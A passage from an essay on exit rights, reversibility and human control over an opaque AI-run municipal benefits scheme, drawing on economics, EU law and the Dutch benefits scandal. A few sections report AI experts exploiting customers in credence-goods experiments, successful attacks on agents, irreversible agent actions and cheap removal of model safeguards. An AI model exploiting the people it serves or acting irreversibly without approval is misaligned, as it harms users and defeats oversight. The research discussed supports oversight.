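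School choice offers the best evidence, and it is mixed. In a reply to Thierer's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (2020), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that exit weakens voice only in the narrow case where some members could force a reform that the others could not win alone, prefer to leave anyway, and can leave when the others cannot. Somin doubts that people who could win a reform would leave instead. But a parent might well do so, because reform can take years and her child is in school now.

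Somin also points to studies in which vouchers improved the public schools that some pupils left. Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023) found this in Florida, where a scholarship program for poorer families grew over many years. Pupils who stayed in public schools facing more competition had better test scores and fewer absences, and the gains were larger for low-income pupils. In Chile, which offered vouchers to every pupil from 1981, Hsieh and Urquiola (2006) found that average results did not improve and that the best public school pupils moved to private schools. The programs differed in many ways, but the contrast fits Taylor's argument, since Florida helped the families who would otherwise have found it hardest to leave.

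### Three conditions, and a way around them

Taylor holds that exit can fully restrain power only if it is legally possible, affordable, and leaves the people who might abuse their power worse off. A benefits scheme could easily meet the first condition and fail the others. Residents might have a legal right to return to the old scheme but no savings to cover the two months without payment, and the company behind the new scheme might earn the same whether they stay or leave.

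Even if the scheme met all three conditions for some residents, the rest might gain nothing. In Hirschman's account, alert customers protect inert ones because a railway or a school has to offer everyone roughly the same quality. But a designer that makes each household a separate offer can improve the terms for only the households about to leave, if it can predict which ones they are.

Insurers have already done this with ordinary statistics. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that home and motor insurers charged new customers low prices and raised them at renewal, most steeply for people they expected to stay. About six million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and together they would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average for their risk. Many customers had been switching insurers all along, but this did little for those who stayed. Since January 2022,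 insurers have not been allowed to quote a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new one.

The town could copy this rule by barring the scheme from using anything that predicts whether a household will leave. This would be hard to enforce, because age, savings and internet use all help to predict leaving, and some of them may also be good measures of need. An auditor could instead compare payments to households with similar needs but different chances of leaving. If those more likely to leave consistently received more, the company would have to justify the difference.

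### What a leaver has to know

The mother still has to decide whether leaving would make her better off. Somin calls moving to a better-run place "foot voting" and argues that people make this choice more carefully than they vote in elections. One vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. A family that moves to another city gets the city it chose, so it has a strong reason to find out about jobs and schools first. In the early twentieth century, many Black Americans in the South who had been denied a decent education still learned a great deal about wages and conditions in the North from relatives, newspapers and labor agents before moving there.

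Foot voters also need less knowledge than ballot voters. A family comparing two cities can see that one has better schools without knowing which policy made them better. The mother, too, only has to compare two payments.

Her reasons to learn won't help if she has nothing to observe. Economists call a service a *credence good* if buyers cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair can't tell whether it needed only a cheap one. Likewise, if the scheme offered the mother training that turned out badly, she couldn't know whether a different course would have gone better.

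*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports the largest test of what protects people in this position, a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Buyers and sellers traded over sixteen rounds. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or major, and only the seller could find out which. A minor treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only minor problems, while a major treatment cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A fixed problem was worth 10 to the buyer and an unfixed one nothing. Anyone who did not trade got 1.6.

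Buyers learned whether the problem had gone away, but not which treatment they had received. A purely selfish seller would therefore always give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and a buyer who expects it will pay no more than 3.4. That leaves the seller at most 1.4 after costs, less than the 1.6 the seller gets by not trading. In theory the market collapses, although both sides could have gained from trading.

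The researchers then varied four conditions:

| Condition | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Sellers had to provide a treatment that fixed the problem | The market worked much better |
| Verifiability | Sellers could charge only for the treatment they had given | Little or no improvement |
| Reputation | Buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before | Little improvement |
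| Competition | Buyers could choose among several sellers | Lower prices and more trade, but no better overall unless sellers were also liable |

The result for verifiability surprised the researchers because equal margins did not make every seller honest. In theory, a seller who charges 6 for the minor treatment and 10 for the major one earns 4 either way and has no reason to cheat, so buyers only need to look for prices with equal margins. In later experiments, the same researchers traced the failure to sellers' differing attitudes toward buyers. Some wanted to help, while others wanted to come out ahead.

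The results on reputation and competition matter most for exit. Buyers in the experiment could recognize a bad seller and choose another, as Hirschman's customers could. This got them lower prices, because buyers can compare prices, but it did not get them better treatment. These buyers could at least see when a treatment had failed. People living under an incomprehensible arrangement may not even see that, so being able to leave should protect them less.

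Similar problems arise outside the laboratory. Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on taxi rides in Athens, where many cabs compete. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were more likely to inflate the bill for those who seemed not to know the local fares.

Erlei (2025) ran credence goods experiments with AI language models as experts in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. Markets with human experts and human customers generally did better than those with AI experts, partly because human experts were more inclined to help and customers trusted them more. AI experts earned more than human ones, at their customers' expense. Erlei also let human experts delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Many chose the best combined result for both sides. These markets did better than the all-human ones, but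 only when customers could see the chosen objective.

This is encouraging because a customer can understand an aim without understanding a diagnosis. But the experiment was designed so that the disclosure was true, whereas a company can publish an excellent aim for its benefits scheme without anyone being able to check whether the scheme pursues it. Liability would require less of residents. The town could make the company pay the difference whenever a household followed the scheme's advice and fell behind on rent, which residents could see for themselves. The company might then avoid households that looked likely to fall behind, so the contract would also have to forbid it from turning anyone away.

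### Who can realistically leave

Liberal philosophers have long debated whether a right to leave is enough to protect people inside religious and cultural groups that treat some members badly. Susan Moller Okin, in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002), argued that a formal right is often useless to the women who need it most. Girls in some groups get less schooling than boys and marry early, so they have fewer ways to support themselves outside. Their upbringing may also make leaving almost unthinkable. Other members know these women are unlikely to leave, so the women's complaints carry less weight within the group. Okin wanted women to have a realistic option to leave, but added that even then a woman would have to give up her family and community to escape unjust treatment.

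Money, like upbringing, can make it hard to leave. A Hutterite colony in Manitoba, which held all its property in common, expelled some members for joining another church. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that they were not entitled to any share of the colony's assets. They were free to live elsewhere, but they had to start again with nothing after years of work.

Making exit easier for both sides can also hurt the weaker one. No-fault divorce gave wives a way out of bad marriages, but it let husbands leave just as easily. In *Republicanism and Markets*, Taylor cites some evidence that it particularly disadvantaged stay-at-home mothers, whose husbands could threaten to leave them in poverty. Taylor proposes funding the weaker party's exit through measures such as shelters, fair division of property and job training. For women in closed communities, Taylor suggests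 civic education in childhood, so that they know their rights and what life outside might offer.

It can also be sensible to make leaving harder for the stronger party, whose departure would leave others stranded, while keeping it easy for people who need to escape. Swedish law, for example, reserves half of a child's normal share of an estate for that child, even an adult whom the parents want to disinherit. This makes it harder for the parents to cut off the child, and the child loses less by breaking with them. Rules that let an employer dismiss staff only for good cause work in much the same way.

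In the town, the company is the party that could strand others by leaving. If it could withdraw on thirty days' notice, it could threaten to do so whenever the council asked for a change, putting thousands of households at risk. The contract could require a year's notice and a deposit that the company would lose if it left early. The same reasoning does not justify making residents stay so that they will complain more. Residents with savings would pay to leave, and the others would lose the little protection they had.

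Taylor accepts that young children and mentally incapacitated elderly people cannot protect themselves by leaving, and that they will often need direct oversight instead. When a scheme pays households, one adult may also decide for everyone whether to stay. A father who controls the bank account could keep the family in a scheme that suits him, or take it out of one that pays for his daughter's childcare. Adults in the same household would need a way to leave separately, which is difficult if the scheme calculates only one sum for all of them.

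### Preparing to leave before anyone needs to

EU regulators don't trust banks to rely on a termination clause alone when they leave a technology provider, even though banks have lawyers and engineers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms need an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It must write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the bank will move its data to another provider or back in-house. The contract must also require the old provider to keep working through a transition period.

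The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, instead puts duties on providers of cloud computing and similar services. A provider may require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must normally complete the move within thirty days after that. If this is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least thirty more days to retrieve its data. Providers may charge only what the switch costs them, and from January 12, 2027, they may charge nothing.

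These rules would help a European town less than they seem to. The ban on charges does not cover services built mostly to one customer's specifications, which might describe a benefits scheme designed for one town. Providers can also withhold data about the internal workings of their service if releasing it would expose trade secrets. The town would get its household records but probably not the model that calculates payments. It could not rebuild the scheme from the records, because nobody knows the scheme's rules. It would have to plan a move to a different scheme, and some households' payments would change sharply on the day it switched.

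Both laws also protect the organization that buys the service, and contain little about the people affected by it. The GDPR gives individuals a right to take their data elsewhere, but only data they provided themselves, and only if the processing rests on consent or a contract. The right does not apply when an authority processes data to carry out a public task, as a town paying benefits normally would. If the mother is to have a right to take with her a record of her payments and the facts behind them, the town will have to grant it.

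The council therefore needs two exit plans, one for the town and one for its residents, and should measure the same things in both:

| What to measure | For a household | For the town |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fees, lost working hours and missed payments | Switching charges, extra staff and running two schemes at once |
| Time | Days from the request to the first correct payment | Months until another scheme can pay every household |
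| What they can take along | Payment history, medical evidence and place on any waiting list | Household records in a format that another provider can use |
| Who can afford to go | Completed departures by income, disability and language | Whether the budget covers a departure in a bad year |
| What the designer loses | Fees that stop when the household leaves | Revenue and reputation that the company would lose with the contract |

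The number of people who leave means little without these figures, because a low number could mean that residents are happy, can't afford to go, or don't know they would be better off elsewhere. Comparing requests to leave with completed departures helps to separate these explanations. If 400 households ask to leave and 90 finish the process, the town should find out what stopped the other 310, and whether they were poorer than the 90.

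A trial run would reveal most of the obstacles. The town could pay fifty households to go back to the old scheme for three months, including some that are behind on rent and some that need an interpreter. It should guarantee that none loses money by taking part. To test its own exit plan, the town could have the old scheme's caseworkers pay a whole district for a month without the company's help. If they can't, the council can't credibly threaten to leave when the contract comes up for renewal.

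The old rules can also make the mother's decision easier. They fill only forty pages and anyone can apply them, so the town could calculate each household's payment under both schemes and print the two figures on every monthly statement. Hers would show $480 and $550, along with the expected cost and length of a switch. The comparison would omit factors such as the quality of the training she is offered, but it would include the money she uses for rent. Calculating payments under the old rules would also keep the caseworkers in practice.

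## Undoing a decision or a whole arrangement

When a household leaves the benefits scheme, the scheme carries on for everyone else. If the council decided after two years that the whole scheme was a mistake and voted to end it, it would have to undo four things.

A *record* is usually the easiest thing to undo. If the file gives the mother two children instead of three, a caseworker can correct it in a minute. Undoing an *action*, such as paying her $480 instead of $550, requires somebody to work out what she is owed and send it. By then, it may be too late to undo the *effects on people*, such as the loss of her apartment over the missing $70 a month. The scheme itself may also be hard to undo because the town has come to *depend* on it, with caseworkers having found other jobs and landlords having set rents based on the new payments.

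Promises of reversal tend to cover records and actions, but the worst harm usually lies in the other two. In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) calls harm "effectively irreversible" when people cannot feasibly be restored to an equivalent position within the time that matters for governance. By that standard, the mother's loss of her apartment is effectively irreversible, even if she might get it back in six years.

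### What it is worth to keep a choice open

A council that doesn't understand the scheme well enough to try to predict whether it will fail has to find out some other way. Economists have worked out what the chance to find out is worth.

A government that preserves a forest now can still clear it later, but it can't undo clearing it. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published it independently the same year. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

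Suppose the scheme has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to the town, in some common unit, and a 40% chance of being worth −100. If the council must adopt it forever or not at all, adopting is worth 20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100), which beats the 0 it gets by rejecting it. If the council could learn for free, before deciding, whether the scheme works, it would adopt only a good one. That would be worth 60 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0). The difference of 40 is the *option value*, which in general is

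E[max(adopt, reject)] − max(E[adopt], E[reject]),

where E stands for expected value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this is never negative. A council that learns something more can always do what it would have done anyway. But the option has value only if waiting brings information. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it, there is nothing to gain from delay if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

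That could easily happen with an incomprehensible scheme. If the council shelves it for two years and nobody works out how it calculates payments, the council will face the same decision knowing no more than before. How the scheme affects households may become clear only once they live under it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "dependent learning" and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. By contrast, researchers can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling any trees.

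When people can learn only by trying, the reasons for waiting become reasons to try on a small scale. The right scale depends on what a trial of that size can reveal. A trial with fifty households would be enough to show whether payments arrive on time, but not whether landlords raise rents once the whole town is on the new scheme.

### A trial needs somebody to notice failure

Now suppose the council can run a trial that costs 10. If the scheme is failing and somebody notices, the town stops it and loses 10 instead of 100. Let *s* be the probability that somebody notices a failure, and assume for now that there are no false alarms.

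| What happens | Probability | Value, including the cost of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme works | 0.6 | 90 |
| It fails and somebody notices | 0.4*s* | −20 |
| It fails and nobody notices | 0.4(1 − *s*) | −110 |

On average, the trial is worth 10 + 36*s*. With perfect detection that is 46, more than twice the 20 the council would get by adopting the scheme irrevocably. But if *s* is below about 0.28, the trial is worth less than irrevocable adoption, because the council learns too little from it to make up for the value lost by running it.

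False alarms lower the trial's value. If *f* is the chance that the council wrongly abandons a scheme that works, the trial is worth 10 + 36*s* − 60*f*. An alarm that went off half the time whether or not the scheme worked would make the trial worth −2, so the council would do better to reject the scheme outright.

Being able to reverse a decision can therefore make up for not foreseeing its harms, but only if someone detects them. Residents will notice when they fall behind on rent, but they may miss slow or scattered harm, such as children changing schools more often. The council could write down before the trial what would count as failure, and have someone other than the company compare households on the two schemes. It also has to act on what it learns. In Australia's Robodebt program, a tribunal member identified the flaw more than two years before the government stopped the program.

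### How well AI agents can undo their actions

An AI *agent* is software that takes actions on its own, such as editing files and sending messages. If the company's AI system runs the scheme as an agent, it might make thousands of small changes a day. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The examples from the town show how these classes might apply.

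| Class | What recovery takes | Example in the town | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a household's file | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | Editing a draft letter | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Booking an interpreter who charges a cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
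| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process | Locking a resident out of an online account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery possible | Sending medical details to a landlord | Never act without explicit approval |

R1 has three requirements, none of which an undo button guarantees. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

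Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, most of which only read information. Of the 203 that could change something, they rated 115 as R4 and only 31 as R1, where a higher number means harder to undo. These ratings are disputable judgments. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 ratings with an AI system's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the original and 67 were higher.

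Their experiments show that a successful undo can still do damage. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved original. Every time, this removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's work. A method that compared the versions and merged them kept the later work, and when both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Likewise, if the town restored all household files from a January backup, it would erase every birth, move and new job reported since.

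Small technical details also affected whether an action could be undone. In Chromium and Firefox, the researchers could recover unsaved text from a plain text box by reopening the closed tab, but in Safari they could not. With a richer text editor, they lost the text in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs to test a rule that makes an agent ask a person before doing anything it can't undo. In 29 of the runs, an attack on the agent had succeeded and could be linked to a particular action. Their rule would have paused before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether an action reads or changes something. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak out. Each rule would also have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. Nobody saw these requests, so the test can't show whether people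 would have refused the right ones, though a caseworker with a thousand to review in one morning probably wouldn't.

Recovery gets harder when an agent has a lasting memory, because one wrong entry can affect many later actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on such systems and found 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information but only 27 with any way to roll it back, the rarest capability in the survey. The count of 27 does not distinguish between reverting a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished task and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and Ding and colleagues consider the last of these rarer still. The survey covers mostly research, so commercial systems may do better.

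They trace the gap to a missing link between each action and the stored information behind it. Suppose the town discovers in June that the scheme has used the wrong rent table since March. Without such links, the town can't list the payments it has to correct. The contract could require the company to store, with every payment, the household data, tables and software version that produced it. The town could then identify whom to repay, even though these records would not explain the payments.

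### What the Dutch state could not repay

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back what it had already paid. Even small paperwork errors could count as evidence of fraud. The authority used a self-learning risk model to help choose which claims to check, but the harsh repayment demands came from law and policy.

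Even repaying the money, which was the easy part, went badly. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the government expected to compensate several thousand victims and ended up paying 44,000 people. According to the newspaper NRC's sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims, and each received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. The government had counted parents as victims if the authority stopped their benefits without sending a letter inviting them to respond. Records showed that many had received such a letter, but the responsible ministers reportedly blocked officials from using those records because they feared seeming to mistreat parents again. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, and said it could not know the number without reassessing every file.

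Courts had also ordered 1,675 children of affected parents into care since 2015, and 555 of them were still not home at the end of 2021, according to figures from the national statistics office that GGZ Totaal reported. *Far more children taken from homes of victims* (NL Times, 2022) points out that the office did not study the reasons for the removals, so these figures alone don't show that the benefits scandal caused them.

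The government-appointed Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen later investigated the causes and concluded in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had damaged home life so badly that a child's removal eventually followed. Debt led to stress, lost jobs and conflict between partners, and youth workers often saw a family's problems without asking what had caused them. The commission's interviews can't establish how many of the 1,675 removals the scandal caused. But in *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands accepted that the scandal had led to care orders that "might otherwise have been prevented".

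Cancelling the debts did not bring the children home. One parent told the commission that debts can be repaid sooner or later, but that the time with a son was lost. In May 2022 the responsible minister promised parents free lawyers but refused to return children without the usual legal procedures, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister pledges legal help for parents caught up in benefit scandal* (2022). Parents found this hard to accept, but there is a case for it, because a court has to ask what is best for the child now. A child who has spent five years with a foster family may have made a life there, so proof that the original decision was wrong no longer settles whether the child should return.

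The case shows a weakness in sorting decisions by the type of action. A payment cut may be irreversible for a family one missed payment away from eviction, even though it looks compensable because the town can always send the money later. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* (2025) partly addresses this by proposing a "forgiveness factor", under which governments would weigh the possible harm and the chance of reversing it before building AI into systems such as digital identity and payments. The town could apply the same test to each household. If a family is already behind on rent, its old payment should continue until a person has checked the cut.

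### How the way back disappears

In the trial example, the town could stop a failing scheme at a loss of 10. If that loss is *L* instead, the trial is worth

10 + 0.4*s*(100 − *L*).

Once *L* reaches 75, the trial is worth no more than irrevocable adoption, even if somebody is certain to notice a failure. *L* tends to grow during a trial.

One reason is that people lose skills they no longer use. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken human oversight by giving overseers less practice. Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients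 before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and working out what to do next without the usual automation. If caseworkers are similar, after two years they may still be able to fill in the old forms but be slower to notice that a claim is inconsistent. Calculating the old payments for the monthly statements would help maintain both skills, provided caseworkers do the difficult cases by hand.

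Alternatives also disappear because keeping them costs money. The council will be tempted to close the old benefits office and cancel its software license, but each of these steps makes going back more expensive. Meanwhile, other organizations start to rely on the new scheme. A bank might use its payment forecasts to approve loans, and the school district might use its household data to plan bus routes. Neither has to tell the council, so the council may not know what would break if it switched the scheme off.

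American companies may already be in this position with AI models from China. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in a joint investigation that businesses were adopting these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The chairmen compared this to Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to remove, years after the first official warning. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports this as a warning that removing the models would also take years. The chairmen themselves estimate that replacing a model would take only "months of work", but they expect the models to be much harder to find. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and the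 buyer may never learn where it came from.

Dependence works somewhat differently here than in the town, because Chinese developers publish these models' *weights*, the numbers that make a model work. A company with its own copy can keep running the model if the developer withdraws. But publishing weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. The committees report that users can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

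David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. An incomprehensible system makes the early stage worse, because even experts can't predict its effects from its design. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, and keeping alternatives available while people learn about the effects.

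The dilemma also has exceptions. Refrigerators and spray cans around the world already relied on CFCs when scientists discovered that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, and later to end it. Industry largely managed to comply because it could develop substitutes.

### Temporary arrangements that stay

A *sunset clause* ends a law or program on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters of the law or program have to win a vote to keep it, rather than critics having to win one to end it.

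Sunset clauses have a mixed record. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it put an end date on sixteen surveillance powers. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two until 2020, when it failed to agree on another extension. Successive versions of Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 remained in force for more than twenty-five years, until a permanent law replaced them. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, by contrast, ended on schedule in 2004, ten years after it began. Texas, which has put most state agencies on a sunset schedule since 1977, has abolished a few dozen and kept most of the rest, often with changes.

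These are well-known cases rather than a representative sample, so the council can't use them to estimate the odds that its own scheme would end. They do suggest that an end date forces a decision but doesn't make it easy. By the time the date arrives, some people have organized their work or lives around the arrangement, and those who would gain from ending it may not know that they would.

A sunset clause can strengthen the designer's bargaining position. In Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets, a proposer can get more from voters when they dread the fallback. If the town's scheme expires on December 31 and the old office has closed, the council must choose between renewing on the company's terms and paying nobody in January. The clause should therefore name a replacement for the scheme, set aside money for it, and schedule an independent evaluation early enough for the council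 to act on a bad result.

### The power to override and stop

Between such votes, somebody must be able to intervene. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk AI systems, which would probably include the town's scheme. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can use a stop button or something similar to halt the system "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. As with Article 86, anyone relying on these duties should check the amended Act to see when they apply.

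It isn't obvious what a safe state is for a benefits scheme. If pressing the stop button ends all payments, thousands of households miss their rent, and no official will dare to press it. It would be safer to repeat last month's payments until the town has decided what to do. To do that, the town needs a stored list of payments and a bank connection that works without the company. It should test both, because they may not work if they have never been used.

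Reversing an output also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. An official who changes $480 back to $550 has complied with Article 14, even if the family has already moved out. And the official still has to recognize that $480 was wrong. A strict reading of the duty to interpret outputs correctly might rule out incomprehensible systems altogether. A looser reading requires only that overseers know what the number means and how reliable such numbers have been.

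Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its AI models to think and behave. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power a substantially further step, one that calls for extreme caution and that it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. It also asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, which leaves open whether a superhuman system would accept such correction.

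This is a company's statement of intent, and it doesn't bind a government that buys the company's products. Anthropic also raises the possibility that people will hand over such power by accident, which is the more likely danger in the town. The council would never vote to put a company's software permanently in charge of its residents' rent, but it might give the software that control by not replacing caseworkers as they retire.

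### When it is better to commit

People need not always choose the option they can undo. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits but is not by itself a reason to reject it. Vaccinating a child is irreversible, and the eradication of smallpox is hopefully irreversible too.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. In the pilot, fewer families fell behind on rent. If full adoption would prevent five evictions a month, a year's trial with a tenth of the town's households would leave about 54 families to lose homes they could have kept. These families are harder to identify than the victims of a failed scheme, because nobody can tell which evictions the scheme would have prevented. The OECD finds a similar conflict in climate policy, where waiting might avoid wasted spending but allows more warming. In the worked example, if the trial cost more than 36 instead of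 10, it would be worth less than immediate, irrevocable adoption, even with perfect detection.

People also need arrangements they can rely on. The mother can't sign a year's lease if the council may change her payment next month, and a resident won't start a two-year training course on a three-month allowance. Businesses react similarly. Pindyck argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that because firms can't recover most of what they invest, a government that wants more investment may achieve more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives. If the town can cancel at any moment, the company has little reason to spend money adapting the scheme to the town's needs.

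It also matters who holds the power to undo. A council that can reverse everything can also reverse the residents' protections, including their right to return to the old scheme, so those protections should be hard to repeal.

The town can get some of both by committing to results while staying free to change how it achieves them. It could guarantee every household a minimum payment for two years, whichever scheme calculates it, and keep the right to cancel the company's contract during that time. The company would probably charge more because its contract could be cancelled, but the guaranteed payment would let the mother sign her lease.

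## When the stronger party controls the alternatives

Suppose that after two years, nine in ten households are still on the new benefits scheme, and the company takes this as proof that they accept it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume rejected a similar argument about governments, that anyone who lives in a country they could leave has tacitly promised to obey its ruler. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who therefore doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard.

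Hume thought the truest example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. A family that moves to the town next year may, like the foreigner, have somewhere else to live, but it can't know the terms, because nobody knows how the scheme sets payments.

A powerful designer can shape people's alternatives, whereas the captain in Hume's example didn't create the ocean that kept his passenger aboard. The designer can worsen what people get if they refuse, control what comes to a vote, own the options they would switch to, or change what they think of those options. The residents could keep every right to refuse, appeal, leave and undo, yet be unable to get anything better by using them.

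### Making the fallback worse

In *One Kind of Power*, Basu (1986) shows that someone can choose to accept an offer and still end up worse off than if the person making it did not exist. Suppose a village worker has a standard of living of 10 because he can buy what he needs from a merchant. Without the merchant, it would be 4. A landlord offers him a job with such low pay and hard work that it would leave him at 5. Normally he would refuse and stay at 10. But the landlord has announced that he will stop buying from the merchant if the merchant serves anyone who refuses his offer. The landlord is the bigger customer, so the merchant would turn the worker away. The worker is left to choose between 5 and 4, and he takes the job.

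Basu's model is algebraic, and these numbers only illustrate it. In the usual economic models, a landlord who makes take-it-or-leave-it offers can push the worker no lower than 10. With influence over the merchant, he can push the worker down to 4 just by saying whom he will and won't trade with. By Nozick's test the worker still accepts voluntarily, since the landlord and the merchant are each entitled to choose their trading partners.

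Basu thinks the bargain is more like a robbery. Suppose a man's happiness is 100 with his life and his watch, 90 without the watch and 0 if he is dead. When a mugger demands the watch, the man's best choice is to hand it over, but he can no longer keep his 100. A shop customer, by contrast, can leave without buying anything and be no worse off than before. The worker's case is harder to recognize because the landlord has always lived in the village, so nobody has seen the worker living at 10.

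Basu acknowledges a weak point in the model. If the worker refuses and the merchant serves him anyway, the landlord gains nothing by boycotting the merchant, so the merchant might not believe the threat. Basu answers that a landlord can have a reputation for vindictiveness. Software could make such a threat more believable, because once a rule is running, nobody has to decide to carry it out. Hatlebakk (2011), in *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal*, found some evidence that landlords have this kind of power. Household survey data supported an extended version of the model, with landlords' influence through merchants depending on how many landlords there were.

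The company could end up in the landlord's position if it also sold the software that the town's real landlords use to screen tenants. Suppose that software gave a lower score to households on the old benefits scheme. The mother could still go back to her $550, but she might not find anyone to rent to her.

This can happen without anybody planning it. In another of Basu's models, people obey an unpopular ruler because they expect others to shun anyone who doesn't. Refusing brings a benefit *n*, a direct punishment *k*, and a loss *d* from being shunned. A person complies if *n* is less than *k* + *d*, which can be true even if *k* is zero. Basu took the idea partly from the Czech writer Václav Havel's account of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window without believing it. The officials who would punish him for taking it down don't believe it either, and they also fear trouble.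 In the town, landlords might prefer tenants on the new scheme only because banks do, while the banks prefer them because landlords do.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, treat the worsening of alternatives as something an employer pays for. In their model, a worker accepts a job only if

value of the job ≥ *ū* − *g*,

where *ū* is what the worker could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm the employer can do to someone who refuses. They call *g* "guns", but it also covers confiscating identity documents, cultivating political ties, and setting up a justice system that favors employers. Each unit of *g* lowers what the employer has to offer by one unit.

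The model implies that employers have the most reason to coerce workers with the worst alternatives. Employers reward success, so they pay more often when people work harder. Coercion saves them some of those payments, so it is most worthwhile against those who work hardest, who are the workers with the worst alternatives. A better alternative therefore helps a worker in two ways, by raising *ū* and by giving the employer less reason to spend on *g*.

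The second benefit may not apply to the town, because the company doesn't need residents to work hard, but another result does apply to it. A worker who escapes one coercive employer may end up with another, so the value of leaving depends on how other employers behave. If every company that sells benefits schemes punishes people for leaving, the town gains little by switching companies.

### Controlling what comes to a vote

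A household can opt out alone, but the council decides on the whole scheme by majority vote. Romer and Rosenthal's official gained a great deal from being the only one who could make a proposal. A designer that can make several proposals in a row may be able to get almost any outcome it wants.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that under certain conditions a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with three voters that fits the council well. Suppose three members compare the current scheme with packages A, B and C:

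| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Current scheme | C | B | A |
| Ben | B | A | Current scheme | C |
| Chloe | A | Current scheme | C | B |

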